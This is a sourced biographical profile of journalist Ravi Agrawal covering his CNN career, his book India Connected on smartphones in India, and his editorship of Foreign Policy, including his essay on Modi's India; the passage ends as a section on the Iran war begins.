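# Ravi Agrawal: from CNN to editor in chief of Foreign Policy

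## Who is Ravi Agrawal, and what did he do at CNN?

Ravi Agrawal (born 16 October 1982) is a journalist and the editor in chief of Foreign Policy (FP), an American magazine and website on world affairs founded in 1970. He also hosts FP Live, the magazine's interview show. He previously spent eleven years at the American news network CNN, first as a producer in London and New York and then as New Delhi bureau chief, in charge of its office and coverage there. His book *India Connected* (2018) is about how cheap smartphones were changing India.

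His career in outline:

- 2006: joins CNN in London as a production assistant
- 2009: helps to launch Connect the World, a daily programme on CNN International, as its senior producer
- 2011: moves to New York, where he is senior producer of Fareed Zakaria GPS
- 1 April 2014: takes over the New Delhi bureau
- 2017: leaves CNN
- April 2018: joins Foreign Policy as managing editor
- November 2020: becomes editor in chief
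- 2022: starts FP Live

### Calcutta and Harvard

Agrawal was four when his family moved from London to Calcutta, now Kolkata. In *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he traced his choice of work to that move and to the arrival of cable television in India a few years later. The differences between the two cultures gave him plenty to ask about, but he never imagined he could make a career of it. When cable brought CNN and the BBC to India in the early 1990s, he started to think about becoming one of the people he saw on screen every day, explaining wars and diplomacy to viewers in many countries.

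Agrawal went to La Martiniere, a school in Calcutta. He regards Calcutta as his real home town and is British only by passport, according to Shirali's 2018 profile *Ravi Agrawal* in the Indian magazine Open. He said that if he had to tick a box, it would be "Indian".

He arrived in the United States to study at Harvard a few days before the attacks of 11 September 2001, an experience he has called formative. exchange4media's *CNN International appoints Ravi Agrawal as New Delhi Bureau Chief* (2014), a trade-press report of a CNN announcement, lists his degree as a Bachelor of Arts in International Relations. A note under an article he wrote in 2002 describes him as a "government concentrator", Harvard's term for a political science major. International relations is a branch of political science, so both descriptions probably refer to the same degree.

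In his first semester he joined The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, where he later became a news editor. He wrote mostly campus news. The Harvard Crimson's *Ravi Agrawal* page lists stories on student society elections, a postponed "kiss-in" and first-year students who were slow to volunteer for public service. He covered world affairs mainly through talks by visiting speakers. He reported on a speech in which Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, warned that global poverty can create conditions for terrorism, and he wrote another story headlined "Annan Wants Aid for Africa". He told Shirali that the paper gave him his "reporting chops".

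Two opinion pieces written from India give a better idea of his views at the time. The first dates from July 2002, when he was nineteen and an intern at the Times of India in New Delhi. His desk stood outside the office of Jug Suraiya, who had created the paper's comic strip about "Dubyaman", a superhero version of President George W. Bush with a shaky knowledge of foreign countries. Agrawal told readers of The Harvard Crimson that the strip had made him reluctant to admit where he studied. He then turned to Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. He argued that India would not give up any of it because the loss would encourage armed separatists in the east and south. Pakistan would not drop its claim either, he wrote, since most Kashmiris are Muslim and Pakistan's clerics would never allow a leader to do so. Indians resented what he called America's "fickle support" on the question.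 He wrote that nobody in Delhi really felt safe from nuclear war, though nobody seemed to worry about it any more. He also remarked that HBO and CNN drew as many viewers as Doordarshan, India's oldest channel, which fits the story about cable television he told the CFR more than twenty years later.

The second piece followed the bombings of 11 July 2006, when seven blasts on Bombay's commuter trains killed more than 200 people. In *Salaam Bombay!*, written from Calcutta ten days later for The Harvard Crimson, Agrawal praised the Indian government for not calling the attack an act of war and for not immediately blaming Pakistan. He reasoned that the bombers were not soldiers and that India should not treat them as soldiers. He wanted better intelligence work, arrests, and continued peace talks with Pakistan. He also asked Indian journalists not to give the bombings a religious or nationalist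 slant before anyone had evidence. As he was writing, a television channel reported that Delhi was delaying the talks because it had evidence of Pakistani involvement. He added this report to the piece but left open whether it was true. According to a note at the end, he would start work in London the next month.

### Producer in London and New York

The job in London was an entry-level one at CNN. Agrawal was a production assistant who ran the teleprompter, the screen from which a presenter reads the script. He told the CFR that he learned from it. Someone who scrolls through scripts for hours every day sees which ones work and how stories change from one bulletin to the next. He became a writer and then a show producer. The programmes he produced from London included CNN Today and two business shows, Business International and World Business Today. He also produced on location in Davos,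 Delhi, Mumbai and elsewhere.

His first senior post was as a senior producer on Connect the World, an hour-long programme that Becky Anderson presented from London. He worked behind the camera, helping to choose, shape and assemble stories and interviews. The programme's unusual brief was to take one event and follow its consequences into other countries. CNN (2009) gave the example of the November 2008 attacks on Mumbai. The programme would cover their effects in Pakistan, Israel and Britain and the history of unrest inside India, then consider what they would mean for the world in the long run. CNN's correspondents would supply reports, and a panel of regular contributors would interpret them. Agrawal has said that the theme suited him. His student column on Dubyaman had taken a similar approach, starting with a newspaper cartoon and ending with the politics of three countries.

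He told the CFR that he launched the programme in 2008, but evidence from the time points to 2009. A CNN press release issued shortly before the G20 summit of 2 April 2009 still listed Anderson's show as upcoming, and it was scheduled to start on Monday 20 April. *Becky Anderson* (2009), a short biography of the presenter, also dates the new prime-time line-up to April 2009. Agrawal may have been including the months of preparation, or he may have misremembered the date by a year. The programme continued after he left it. CNN moved it to Abu Dhabi in April 2014, with more stories from the Middle East and a daily business section.

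In 2011 Agrawal moved to New York to work on Fareed Zakaria GPS, CNN's Sunday programme on world affairs, and he was its senior producer until 2014. Zakaria, an Indian-born American writer on foreign policy, presents the programme and conducts the interviews.

The awards listed in Agrawal's biographies date from his time as senior producer, when the programme won a Peabody Award, an American prize for broadcasting, and received three Emmy nominations. The Peabody came in 2012, for the programme's commentary on Iran and for a prime-time special about fixing American education. The Emmy nominations, in the news and documentary section, came in 2012 and 2013. All of these honours went to the programme and its team. Aspen Security Forum's *Ravi Agrawal* accurately says that he "has shared" the Peabody and the nominations as a television producer. Vail Symposium's *Ravi Agrawal* describes them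 more loosely as recognition of his work in television news, which a reader could easily take to mean personal prizes.

Agrawal also received two distinctions individually. Asia Society's *Ravi Agrawal* page records that the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, named him a Young Global Shaper in 2013, and that the Asia Society, an American institution, named him an Asia 21 Young Leader in 2016. Both schemes bring together people whom the organisers expect to become influential. He stayed in the Forum's scheme until 2016 and also sat on its expert councils on India, for two years, and geopolitics, for four.

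### New Delhi bureau chief

By 2014 Agrawal had spent eight years at CNN without working as a reporter. He told the CFR that much of a producer's work is taking information other journalists have collected, editing it, tying it "up into a nice bow" and sending it out. He felt he had not done enough journalism in the field, so he chose to go back to India.

CNN announced his appointment in February 2014, and he started on 1 April. Ellana Lee, who ran CNN International in the Asia-Pacific region, called the choice "very timely" because India was about to hold a general election. She also cited his knowledge of India and his experience on the network's global shows. He oversaw newsgathering for television and the website across South Asia, and he also travelled through the region as a correspondent, appearing on CNN International and writing for CNN.com.

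Some of his work there was still a producer's. The Vail Symposium biography says he was "responsible for" exclusive interviews with President Barack Obama and with Narendra Modi, who became India's prime minister after the 2014 election, but this does not necessarily mean that he asked the questions. Zakaria is the interviewer in the transcript of CNN's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi in a Global Television Exclusive*, which India's foreign ministry published. If this is the interview the biography refers to, Agrawal worked on it off camera.

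Agrawal regularly covered Modi's government on camera. On 26 May 2015 he assessed the prime minister's first year in office for CNN's viewers. That August he reported on Modi's visit to the United Arab Emirates, in a piece CNN headlined "Modi doing away with Indian non-alignment". Non-alignment, India's policy of joining neither side in the Cold War, remained a slogan of Indian diplomacy long afterwards.

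Agrawal had more room to explain things in his written work. The best example is *India's caste system* (Agrawal, 2016), an article from 23 February 2016 that starts with a memory of school. His civics teacher told the class that caste discrimination was a thing of the past, but the pupils knew it was not. Surnames revealed people's caste, political parties courted particular castes, and families arranged marriages with caste in mind.

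Agrawal wrote the article in response to protests by the Jats, a community of farmers and traders in the northern state of Haryana. Protesters had set fire to buildings and blocked highways, and at least 16 people had died in clashes with the police. He had written a first version in August 2015, when hundreds of thousands of Patels, a landowning community in Gujarat, demonstrated over the same grievance. Both groups objected to India's quotas, which reserved about 49 per cent of government jobs and university places for historically oppressed castes. Protesters asked CNN why it should be harder for them to get a job or a degree. Agrawal answered that the people the quotas are meant to help make up about two thirds of the population.

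The anger came from castes that were fairly well off and locally dominant, which Agrawal explained by the decline in landholdings. He cited government figures, from an essay by Vipul Mudgal on the Indian news site The Wire, that put the average holding at 2.63 acres in 1960 and 1.06 acres in 2003. Families whose standing had rested on farmland were losing it as the country became more urban and more dependent on services, and the new jobs were scarce. The figures are averages for all of India, so they are better evidence of the general decline than of the particular case of the Jats or the Patels. Still, the argument let him defend the quotas as something most Indians had come to appreciate while insisting that the protesters' grievances "are not imagined".

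In March 2017, Agrawal reported on bonded labour from a village in Uttar Pradesh, a state of more than 200 million people, for the Freedom Project, CNN's long-running series on modern slavery. In bonded labour, a moneylender or employer makes people work off a debt. The practice is illegal in India, but enforcement is lax, and many of the labourers cannot read, so they cannot check the interest they are charged. CNN (2017) profiled two children. Sitara, who was 13 or 15 (she had no birth certificate, and she and her mother disagreed), had carried bricks at a kiln to help pay off her parents' debt of 50,000 rupees, about $800, and said she was routinely beaten there. Her family was now free, and she was a top pupil at a village school sponsored by the charity Voices4Freedom. Pappu, aged 12, still worked more than ten hours a day at the kiln and slipped away to the classroom for one hour.

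Peggy Callahan, the charity's co-founder, provided most of the context. In that village, 84 people had gained their freedom and a few dozen were still in bondage. She thought the rest would eventually be free, because each escape makes it harder for kiln owners to keep the others. Agrawal largely shared her hope, and he ended his report with the children dancing at school. The report is strongest on what he saw and on what the children and Sitara's mother told him. It quotes no kiln owner, police officer or official, and the forecast comes from Callahan, whose organisation runs the school.

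Travelling for stories like these also gave him the material for *India Connected*. He has said he spent about three years in the Delhi post. According to the Vail Symposium biography, he worked at CNN for more than eleven years. He started in August 2006, so by that count he left no earlier than August 2017. He then took a break to work on the book before joining Foreign Policy.

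## What does India Connected argue, and has it held up?

Agrawal moved back to India in 2014, an election year. The mobile network Idea was running advertisements in which a boastful politician meets a voter who knows the facts. The slogan, "No Ulloo Banaoing", mixes Hindi and English and means roughly "no more making fools of us". Agrawal told Shirali that he found the campaign's idea "intoxicating", and it prompted him to go to the countryside to look for stories about people and their phones. But he also called the promise that a phone could improve your life "propaganda", and said that much of his book explored that promise.

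### The first and only computer

In 2000 about half of Americans were online. Most already had a computer and a telephone line at home, so they only had to connect the two. They later moved on to broadband, wifi and smartphones. In India only about 2 per cent of people then had a computer and 3 per cent a landline. Most of the rest skipped those stages and first went online on a mobile phone.

Agrawal builds his thesis on this difference. "The West's evolution is India's revolution," he told The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. For most Indians, he said on the Chicago Council on Global Affairs podcast *What Happens When a Billion Indians Finally Get Online?*, the smartphone is their "first and only computer", as well as their first camera and music player. In a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he added their first television and perhaps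 their first alarm clock. It also gives young people in a conservative society a private screen on which they can flirt as they never could in public. Agrawal expected the phone to change far more in India than in America because it gave an Indian villager all of these things at once, but gave an American only a little convenience.

None of this could happen until phones and data were cheap. A new iPhone cost most of an average Indian's yearly income, but local and Chinese firms sold smartphones for $50 to $200. In late 2016 Mukesh Ambani, India's richest man, launched the Jio mobile network and gave away data for a limited period. Jio had more than 100 million customers after six months, according to *The transformative rise of the smartphone in India*, a New Statesman review (Balch, 2019). Agrawal attributes the whole change to private business and thinks the best thing the government did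 was "to largely get out of the way".

According to the publisher's description of *India Connected* (Agrawal, 2018), 20 million Indians were online in 2000 and 465 million in 2017, with more than a billion expected by 2025. On the podcast, Agrawal was more cautious and forecast about 800 million by 2025, "maybe even a billion".

Both forecasts were good, but Agrawal's more cautious one was better. India's telecoms regulator, TRAI, counted 1.029 billion internet subscribers at the end of 2025. However, TRAI's *Indian Telecom Services Performance Indicator Report* (2026) also gives 116 subscribers for every 100 people in the cities, so some people must have more than one subscription. A survey of people is a better test. *India's internet user base tops 950 million* (Sangani, 2026) reports that the Internet and Mobile Association of India, an industry body, put the number of active users in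 2025 at 958 million, which is a little short of the billion in the publisher's description and comfortably within the range Agrawal gave on the podcast.

He also said that most of the growth would come from villages. The industry survey supports him, as 57 per cent of users were rural, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Internet User Base Crosses 950 Million In 2025* (2026). That is about 546 million people, but TRAI counts only 434 million rural subscriptions. Villagers who share a phone or buy a SIM card in town could account for the gap. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the official count rose from 116 to 127 subscriptions per 100 people in the cities, but only from 47.6 to 48.3 in the countryside, according to The Week (2026). Roughly a third of Indians are still offline. Freedom House, an American group that rates countries on internet freedom, noted in its 2024 assessment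 that mobile data in India is cheap but access still varies with region, language, class and gender.

### The comparison with the car

Agrawal often compares the smartphone in India with the car in twentieth-century America. The car led to interstate highways, suburbs and commuting. For many young Americans, it was also their first private space, their first big possession and, at least in films, the place where they had their first kiss. He thinks young Indians see their phones similarly, as a sign of freedom and a chance of a better life. They also use their phones to show who they are, with gold covers and carefully chosen ringtones. Shirali asked whether this showing off simply reinforced hierarchy. Agrawal agreed that it did, but said people who wanted to redefine themselves could do so with a phone.

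He also uses the comparison as a warning. Cars kill people, so governments and companies pay for campaigns about seat belts and drink-driving, and he wanted similar campaigns for phones.

The Asian Review of Books review of *India Connected* suggests air conditioning as a better analogy than Agrawal's, which is the car in America. Air conditioning made factories and growing cities possible in the hot American South, which then started to catch up with the rest of the country. Phones that understand speech might do the same for India's poorer regions by including people who cannot read. This claim is narrower than Agrawal's and easier to check. His comparison is weakest on the role of the state. American drivers needed public roads, and the government built the interstates, whereas Agrawal credits India's government mainly for not interfering.

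### Women, work and marriage

The book has three parts, on opportunity, society and the state, and its tone gradually darkens. It opens in a village in Rajasthan, in the north-west, with Phoolwati, an "internet saathi" (internet companion) employed by Google to teach other village women how to go online. She cycles from village to village and shows women who cannot read that they can ask the phone questions in Hindi. They ask to see the Taj Mahal, and a video appears. They can also ask about the weather or what to plant. Phoolwati's children, who have no good school nearby and only unreliable electricity, had started to learn from YouTube.

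This is the best case for Agrawal's thesis. India had more than 250 million illiterate people, and earlier forms of the internet were of little use to them. By 2025, 44 per cent of Indian users were using features such as voice search, image search and chatbots, according to Sangani, though that figure does not separate voice from the rest. But Phoolwati worked for a company that gains from every new user, and the Taj Mahal demonstration does not show that incomes rose or harvests improved. Agrawal also complicates his own thesis by visiting a village in Gujarat whose council had banned mobile phones for girls.

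Agrawal's argument about jobs relied heavily on companies' public statements. India needed about a million new jobs a month. Uber had created more than half a million since 2014, he said, and its Indian rival Ola claimed a million. He thought driving, packing and delivery suited the skills of young people looking for work, and considered such jobs fairly well paid by Indian standards. He admitted that smartphones might destroy jobs in the long run. Some drivers were already unhappy, and the book reports strikes at both companies over cuts to drivers' subsidies.

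The chapter on marriage has the most surprising findings. Simran met her husband through a dating app after her parents had tried and failed to arrange a marriage. Telling the family can be as hard as finding a partner. One couple in the book, who met on the Indian app Truly Madly, invented a different story for their relatives. In an extract that Thrive Global published, Agrawal explains how the app tries to take over the vetting that families used to do. Applicants provide several kinds of identification, and the company telephones their family and workplace. It rejects about a quarter of applicants. Profiles feature favourite films and songs instead of caste. Four fifths of the users are men. Most couples who match chat but never meet, and the extract describes this as the way young Indians are learning to date. Much of this information comes from the app's founder, Sachin Bhatia, who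 had a commercial interest in promoting it.

Agrawal had expected the apps to make young Indians more Western, but he found that many of them filtered possible partners by ethnicity, language, income or schooling, and that couples who met online soon compared horoscopes. He told Shirali that this surprised him and that he did not think either way was better. He also told The National that the internet had astrology and prayer apps, and that millions of Indians used WhatsApp to wish everyone they knew a good morning.

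### False news, pornography and addiction

"I'm deeply worried about fake news," Agrawal told Shirali. He said Americans in the 1990s had learned to be sceptical by forwarding chain emails that threatened bad luck in love, then hearing from a friend that they were silly. Indians were going through twenty years of such lessons in one or two. They had more than 200 million WhatsApp accounts, and many users had never used email or seen a doctored photograph.

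In 2015 a mob beat a Muslim man to death for supposedly keeping beef in his kitchen, after fake images had spread on WhatsApp. Agrawal claimed only that phones had made gullibility "more visible", not that they had made people more gullible. Still, a lie can reach thousands of people by phone within minutes, and he thought WhatsApp's new limits on forwarding might not be enough.

Agrawal wanted a national media literacy campaign that would teach people to question the source of a report and look for hidden motives. The government and private companies would run it together, as they had run programmes on sex education and road safety. Since firms such as Samsung and Jio were flooding the country with cheap phones and data, he thought they should help teach people how to use them.

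False news also weakens one of his more hopeful arguments. He describes India as a "low-trust" society, a term from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. People expect systems to fail, so they carry SIM cards from two networks and pay for Uber rides in cash. They arrive late because they expect everyone else to be late. On the podcast he suggested that maps and alarm clocks might make people more punctual and so build trust. When Shirali asked him about this, he said that it could go either way, and that false news might make Indians trust each other even less. He never settled the point, but a lynching seems likely to damage trust more than a map app could build it.

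Agrawal's evidence is thinner on pornography and addiction. He told his audience in Pennsylvania that the head of a large wireless company had put pornography at 70 per cent of its bandwidth, without naming the man or the company. He also called pornography "a contributing factor" in sexual violence against women, which may be right, but he offered no research to support it. He describes "nomophobia", the fear of being without one's phone, and he himself "had a moment of panic" in the Andaman Islands when he had no internet. He also describes clinics that had opened in Bengaluru and Delhi to treat heavy users, and a doctor in the book predicts a "catastrophe" unless India runs a major awareness campaign. The research he cites on depression found a correlation among American teenagers, which does not establish that phones cause depression, in India or anywhere else.

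### Internet shutdowns

The book's strongest reporting is from Kashmir. Agrawal flew to Srinagar in July 2017 to find out how a government turns off the internet, and describes what he learned in *The inside story of how India shuts down the internet in Kashmir*, an extract from the book. The owner of an internet company, whom he calls Mr F, told him that the police order a shutdown by phone. Mr F then has his chief engineer block all data for every customer, and about a dozen other providers do the same. A written order follows as "a formality".

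The longest blackout until then had started in July 2016, after the army killed Burhan Wani, a 22-year-old militant with a large following on social media. Mr F said it cost him 40 per cent of his business that year. Agrawal writes that Kashmir had "no internet at all" for nearly the rest of 2016, though he adds that the state-owned provider sometimes worked, slowly. Mr F is anonymous, but he showed Agrawal a binder full of government orders, including one from April 2017 that banned 22 social media sites. After the government blocked Facebook, a Kashmiri teenager named Shafiq built his own social network, Kashbook.

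Agrawal told Shirali that India had more internet shutdowns than Syria or Iraq, and that he was surprised how little Indians discussed it. If the government cut off Khan Market, an expensive shopping district in Delhi, he said, it would be national news. He was right about the numbers, and Human Rights Watch found that India had shut down the internet more often than any other country since 2018. Kashmir also had another blackout from 2019 to 2021, which broke the 2016 record by lasting 18 months, as Context's *'Living in the stone age'* reported.

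India no longer has the most internet shutdowns of any country. Access Now's *One region, half the world's shutdowns* (2026) counts 65 in India in 2025 and at least 95 in Myanmar, which had the most for the second year running. India's total has fallen while the global total has risen, from 289 in 2023 to 313 in 2025, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*. India still accounts for about a fifth of shutdowns worldwide.

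Agrawal wanted "some codification of the process", with rules on who decides, for what reason and with what justification, rather than an end to shutdowns. India now has much of this on paper. The Supreme Court requires each order to explain why a shutdown is necessary and why nothing milder would work, and a committee reviews the orders. But officials can treat these rules as a formality. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, found that the government of Manipur, a north-eastern state, kept issuing essentially the same order with little changed but the dates. In *Let The Net Work 2.0* (2025), SFLC.in, a legal group that has tracked shutdowns since 2012, still considers the legal framework inadequate. Codification has helped less than Agrawal hoped because nobody has made officials give real reasons.

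### What reviewers thought

Most reviewers liked the book and found it easy to read. Balch called it "smart, sympathetic and highly readable". The novelist Amitav Ghosh (2018) praised it as "a remarkable work of non-fiction", though he also mentions that he has known Agrawal since Agrawal's student days. The anthropologist Amanda Weidman (2021) reviewed it in the *Journal of Asian Studies* together with Sirpa Tenhunen's *A Village Goes Mobile*, a book on phones and social change in rural India.

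Balch's main complaint was that Agrawal builds every chapter the same way, with a vignette, some human stories, a few experts and a punchy ending. This works in a magazine, Balch wrote, but over a whole book the characters start to seem "more like props than people". Suchismita Chattopadhyay, an anthropology researcher who reviewed the book for the Indian news site Scroll.in, objected that it covers so much that it "spreads itself too thin". She gave the example of an auto-rickshaw driver who suffered when the government abruptly withdrew high-value banknotes in 2016. Agrawal never finds out why the driver still believed the withdrawal was good for the country.

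Chattopadhyay also found a factual error. Agrawal wrote that two ministers caught watching pornography in a state assembly were from Kerala, when they were from Karnataka. The mistake does not affect his argument, but the scandal was well known in India and an editor should have noticed the error.

Several reviewers wanted a clearer argument. The Book Review, an Indian journal, found that Agrawal offers glimpses of a changing country without developing a thesis about them. Chattopadhyay thought he did have a thesis, that the phone is a catalyst for changes already under way but will not end poverty or illiteracy. She regretted that he left it to the conclusion. He was much more direct in interviews, telling Shirali, the Chicago Council and the audience in Pennsylvania that the phone was a catalyst. On the podcast, he said that inequality had too many other causes to blame it on the phone.

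Shirali complained that the book deals "rather too cursorily" with Aadhaar, the national identity system, which stores Indians' biometric data. Agrawal replied that activists pointed to data breaches and ignored the benefits, while the government would not admit to any fault. He said that if officials were open about the problems, people would trust them more. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why he gave the subject so little space.

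Balch also wished Agrawal had put more of himself into the book. He enjoyed the story of a failed attempt to catch an Uber in Delhi and the memories of early mobile phones in Calcutta, but could not tell how Agrawal felt about the changes he described. Other readers seem to have had the same trouble. Ghosh came away thinking the dangers were at least as great as the benefits, while the former diplomat Kishore Mahbubani, in an endorsement for the publisher, recommended the book to anyone who wanted to understand "why India will succeed". On the podcast, Agrawal said he was more positive than worried, partly because India's Supreme Court had actively protected free speech and privacy, and because people who had never had access to information were now getting it. He expected the optimism to fade with time, "as it does with any new invention".

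## How did he come to edit Foreign Policy, and what has he changed?

Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist, and his friend Warren Demian Manshel founded Foreign Policy in 1970, during the Vietnam War, as a quarterly journal for alternative views of American foreign policy. Huntington wanted it to be "serious but not scholarly, lively but not glib". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, became its sole owner in 1978, relaunched it in 2000 as a bimonthly magazine for a wider public, and sold it to The Washington Post Company in 2008. Carnegie's president, Jessica Mathews, said in *Carnegie Announces Sale of Foreign Policy Magazine to The Washington Post Company* (2008) that the magazine had outgrown a non-profit owner and needed a commercial publisher.

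The buyer sold its newspaper in 2013 and renamed itself Graham Holdings. It still listed FP among its businesses in its February 2026 results, along with the online magazine Slate, the education company Kaplan, several television stations and a chain of car dealerships. FP now prints four issues a year and publishes online every day. It relies on subscriptions and also runs an events business. Graham Holdings (2026) reported that FP's revenue rose in the last quarter of 2025 but so did its losses, without giving separate figures for the magazine.

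### From managing editor to editor in chief

In August 2017 Graham Holdings announced that Jonathan Tepperman would take over as editor in chief of Foreign Policy that September. Tepperman had been managing editor of Foreign Affairs, FP's older rival. Agrawal joined him at FP as managing editor in April 2018.

After eleven years in television, Agrawal had to learn how to edit long magazine articles and arguments by experts. He told CFR that his new employers gave him a lot of room to learn, and that the hard part was mastering the medium quickly. Otherwise he found the move "seamless", since he was still making complicated ideas and fast-moving events clear. Like a producer, an editor mostly tidies up other people's material, but an editor of experts also has to decide whether an argument is sound.

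FP announced Agrawal's promotion on 24 November 2020, three weeks after Joe Biden won the US presidential election. Tepperman became editor at large, a role that would include writing for the website and taking part in podcasts and online events. An agency report, Daily Excelsior's *Foreign Policy magazine names Ravi Agrawal as its Editor-in-Chief*, quotes FP's chief executive, Ann McDaniel, as saying that Tepperman had decided he wanted to speak more directly to readers. Agrawal said that the whole world was waiting to see how American foreign policy would change, and that FP would tell that story.

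### Readers and writers outside America

The clearest change under Agrawal is the separate weekly newsletters on Africa, China, Latin America, South Asia and Southeast Asia. He wants people who live in these regions to write about them, so that readers get more than Washington's view. He also wants to avoid "parachute journalism", in which a reporter flies in for a crisis and then leaves.

In *Insider Outsider* (2026), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, Agrawal said that about half of FP's subscribers are now in the United States and half abroad. He presented this as an expansion, saying FP had kept its traditional audience of foreign policy professionals and added to it.

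It is harder to tell how much of the expansion is his doing. *FP Solutions*, a Foreign Policy brochure that was online by January 2013, put 40 per cent of FP's readers outside the United States. That figure counts monthly readers and Agrawal's counts paying subscribers, so the two do not show a trend. But it suggests that FP had a large foreign readership well before he arrived. Agrawal named India, Canada, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Germany among the countries with many subscribers. He named none in Africa or Latin America, although FP has a newsletter on each.

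The magazine's total audience is much larger than its subscriber base. The World Economic Forum's *Foreign Policy Group* page puts the total at more than 6 million people, including social media followers and event guests. The magazine's circulation was 35,000 at the end of 2021.

### The price and the paywall

Agrawal admits that FP is "a fairly expensive subscription". He defends the price by pointing out that advertising has shrunk across the industry, and that publications that live on web traffic depend on big technology companies' algorithms, which can change at any time. A publication that charges its readers enough can deal with them directly and, as he told CFR, control its own destiny. FP has not fully reached that point, because its losses are growing and it also depends on its owner's patience.

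He also told CFR that a publication behind a strict paywall risks operating in a "closed ecosystem", and that editors are always looking for ways out. The problem is worse for FP than for most publications because Agrawal wants a worldwide readership, but a price high enough to sustain a Washington magazine excludes many readers in poorer countries.

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Agrawal made FP's coverage of the war free for 48 hours to anyone who registered. He said that the debate about the war was still live and that he wanted people around the world to be able to read the articles. FP had also been arguing that some of the worst effects would fall on Asia and the global South, on countries such as Pakistan and the Philippines that import most of their energy from the Gulf and have little money to subsidise it, so it made sense to let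 people there read that argument.

CJR presents the decision as a choice of the public interest over the business model, but Agrawal said openly that he hoped some of the new readers would one day subscribe. The free articles had attracted many, including some who had felt unable to afford FP. Offering free access in exchange for readers' details is a normal way to sell subscriptions. It can also serve the public, but two days of access did little to open the closed ecosystem permanently.

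### His editorial principles

Agrawal cares more about what a writer knows than about the writer's politics. He told CJR that an argument in FP should rest on expertise, deep study or "lived experience", and that the magazine publishes academics, policymakers and practitioners alongside journalists. This test is broad enough to include someone who has lived through a war, a professor who has studied it, and a former official with an interest in defending their own record.

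He calls FP nonpartisan. As evidence, he said it had been very critical of both the Biden administration, over the withdrawal from Afghanistan and its handling of the Middle East after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the Trump administration, over the Middle East, the Iran war and the breach with Europe. "The Original Sin of Biden's Foreign Policy", an article the website was promoting in 2024, supports the claim about Biden, as it traced his administration's weaknesses to Afghanistan. However, FP endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016, before Agrawal's time, which was its first endorsement of a candidate.

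The principle Agrawal explained at greatest length is that a foreign story does not need to end by telling American readers how it affects the United States, though editors in Washington often require this. He told CJR that if India and Pakistan go to war, two of the six most populous countries in the world are fighting, and the analysis does not need to end with "and this matters for Washington". He similarly advises younger journalists to distrust every government's version of events and to resist putting their own nation at the centre.

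Maurice Oniang'o, the Kenyan journalist who interviewed Agrawal for CJR, asked about a common criticism that Western media frame conflicts differently according to geography, race and strategic importance. Agrawal accepted that at least part of it might apply to FP. "We are not perfect," he said, adding that the magazine could do much more. He pointed to its long discussions of Sudan, Ethiopia, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and to its search for contributors from places it covers too little. These efforts address how much attention a war gets. But the criticism was also about framing, such as whose deaths a writer describes and whose reasons a writer takes seriously, and he gave no example of an article FP would now edit differently. Local contributors may help with framing, but only if editors in Washington let them choose the angle.

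### Modi's India

Agrawal's first FP essay to attract notice was "India Has a Mindset Problem", published on the website on 6 April 2019, when he was still managing editor. It was part of FP's nomination for a 2020 National Magazine Award, the main American prize for magazines, in the columns and commentary category. The American Society of Magazine Editors' *Columns and Commentary* (2020) lists four nominated articles from a regular FP feature called Decoder, three of them by other writers. The award went to Catapult, an online magazine, for three columns on disability by s.e. smith.

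Five years later, just before a general election, he wrote a much longer essay, *The New Idea of India*, for a Foreign Policy issue on the country. The title plays on *The Idea of India*, a 1997 book in which the political scientist Sunil Khilnani argued that democracy, rather than religion or culture, had shaped India. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, stood for that idea and wanted a liberal, secular state. Agrawal argued that Narendra Modi had replaced it with another. In his account, Modi keeps elections and expands welfare, but defines the nation through Hinduism and prefers a powerful leader to a liberal one, even at the expense of individual rights.

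Few readers of FP would have disputed that description, but his explanation, which he borrowed from economics, was contentious. Foreign writers usually concentrate on supply, meaning a gifted politician with weak opponents. Agrawal wanted them to consider demand as well. Modi's party, the BJP, had set out its Hindu-first programme in its manifestos, so voters knew what they were voting for. Its share of the national vote still rose from 31 per cent in 2014 to 37 per cent in 2019. In a large Pew Research Center survey, 64 per cent of Hindus said that being Hindu was very important to being "truly Indian". If the demand is real, another leader like Modi will follow him, and foreign governments waiting for Nehru's India to return will be disappointed. Agrawal ended by suggesting that, if the BJP kept winning, the liberal period might come to look like an "aberration".

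He criticised Modi's government, describing the erosion of the press and the courts, the government's silence as Muslims faced growing menace, and the sudden withdrawal of banknotes in 2016, which he called a stunt that cut growth by nearly two percentage points. He also included differing views from the novelist Arundhati Roy, who spoke of a descent into fascism, and the historian Mukul Kesavan, who preferred the term "majoritarianism", a politics that needs a minority to mobilise against.

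Agrawal's evidence for demand is weaker than the conclusion he drew from it. In 2019 more than 60 per cent of voters chose parties other than the BJP, and he himself noted that it was much less popular in the richer south. Many BJP voters had other reasons for their choice, some of which appear in the essay. For example, access to piped water in rural areas had risen from about 17 per cent to more than 75 per cent in a few years. Pratap Bhanu Mehta, a political scientist whom Agrawal interviewed, said Indians were willing to accept trade-offs and did not see the majoritarian agenda as a deal-breaker, which describes tolerance of the agenda rather than demand for it.

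Agrawal defended the argument when Amelia Lester, Foreign Policy's executive editor, questioned him in *Why Modi Is So Popular*, an FP Live discussion. He called it "somewhat controversial" and made the more modest claim that there must be "at least some broader desire" for the BJP's vision among those who vote for it. He also said the idea was "new-old", because Hindu nationalists had proposed it in the 1920s and lost the argument at independence.

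Lester pointed out that Agrawal had barely mentioned the opposition. Agrawal blamed its weakness partly on Rahul Gandhi, the reluctant leader of the Congress party, and partly on the BJP, which had "been able to use levers of the state" against its rivals. Congress could not access its own bank accounts during the campaign because of a tax dispute. This complicates Agrawal's case, since votes are a poor measure of demand when one side has trouble paying for its campaign. In the election that followed, the demand he described held steady, with the BJP's share of the vote falling by less than one point, but the party lost its majority in parliament and Modi needed coalition partners to stay in office.

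### Iran and American power

Agrawal told CFR that the role of American power had been a theme throughout his twenty years in journalism, and that he tried to show both its good and its harmful effects. His two main essays on the Iran war are almost entirely about the harmful effects.

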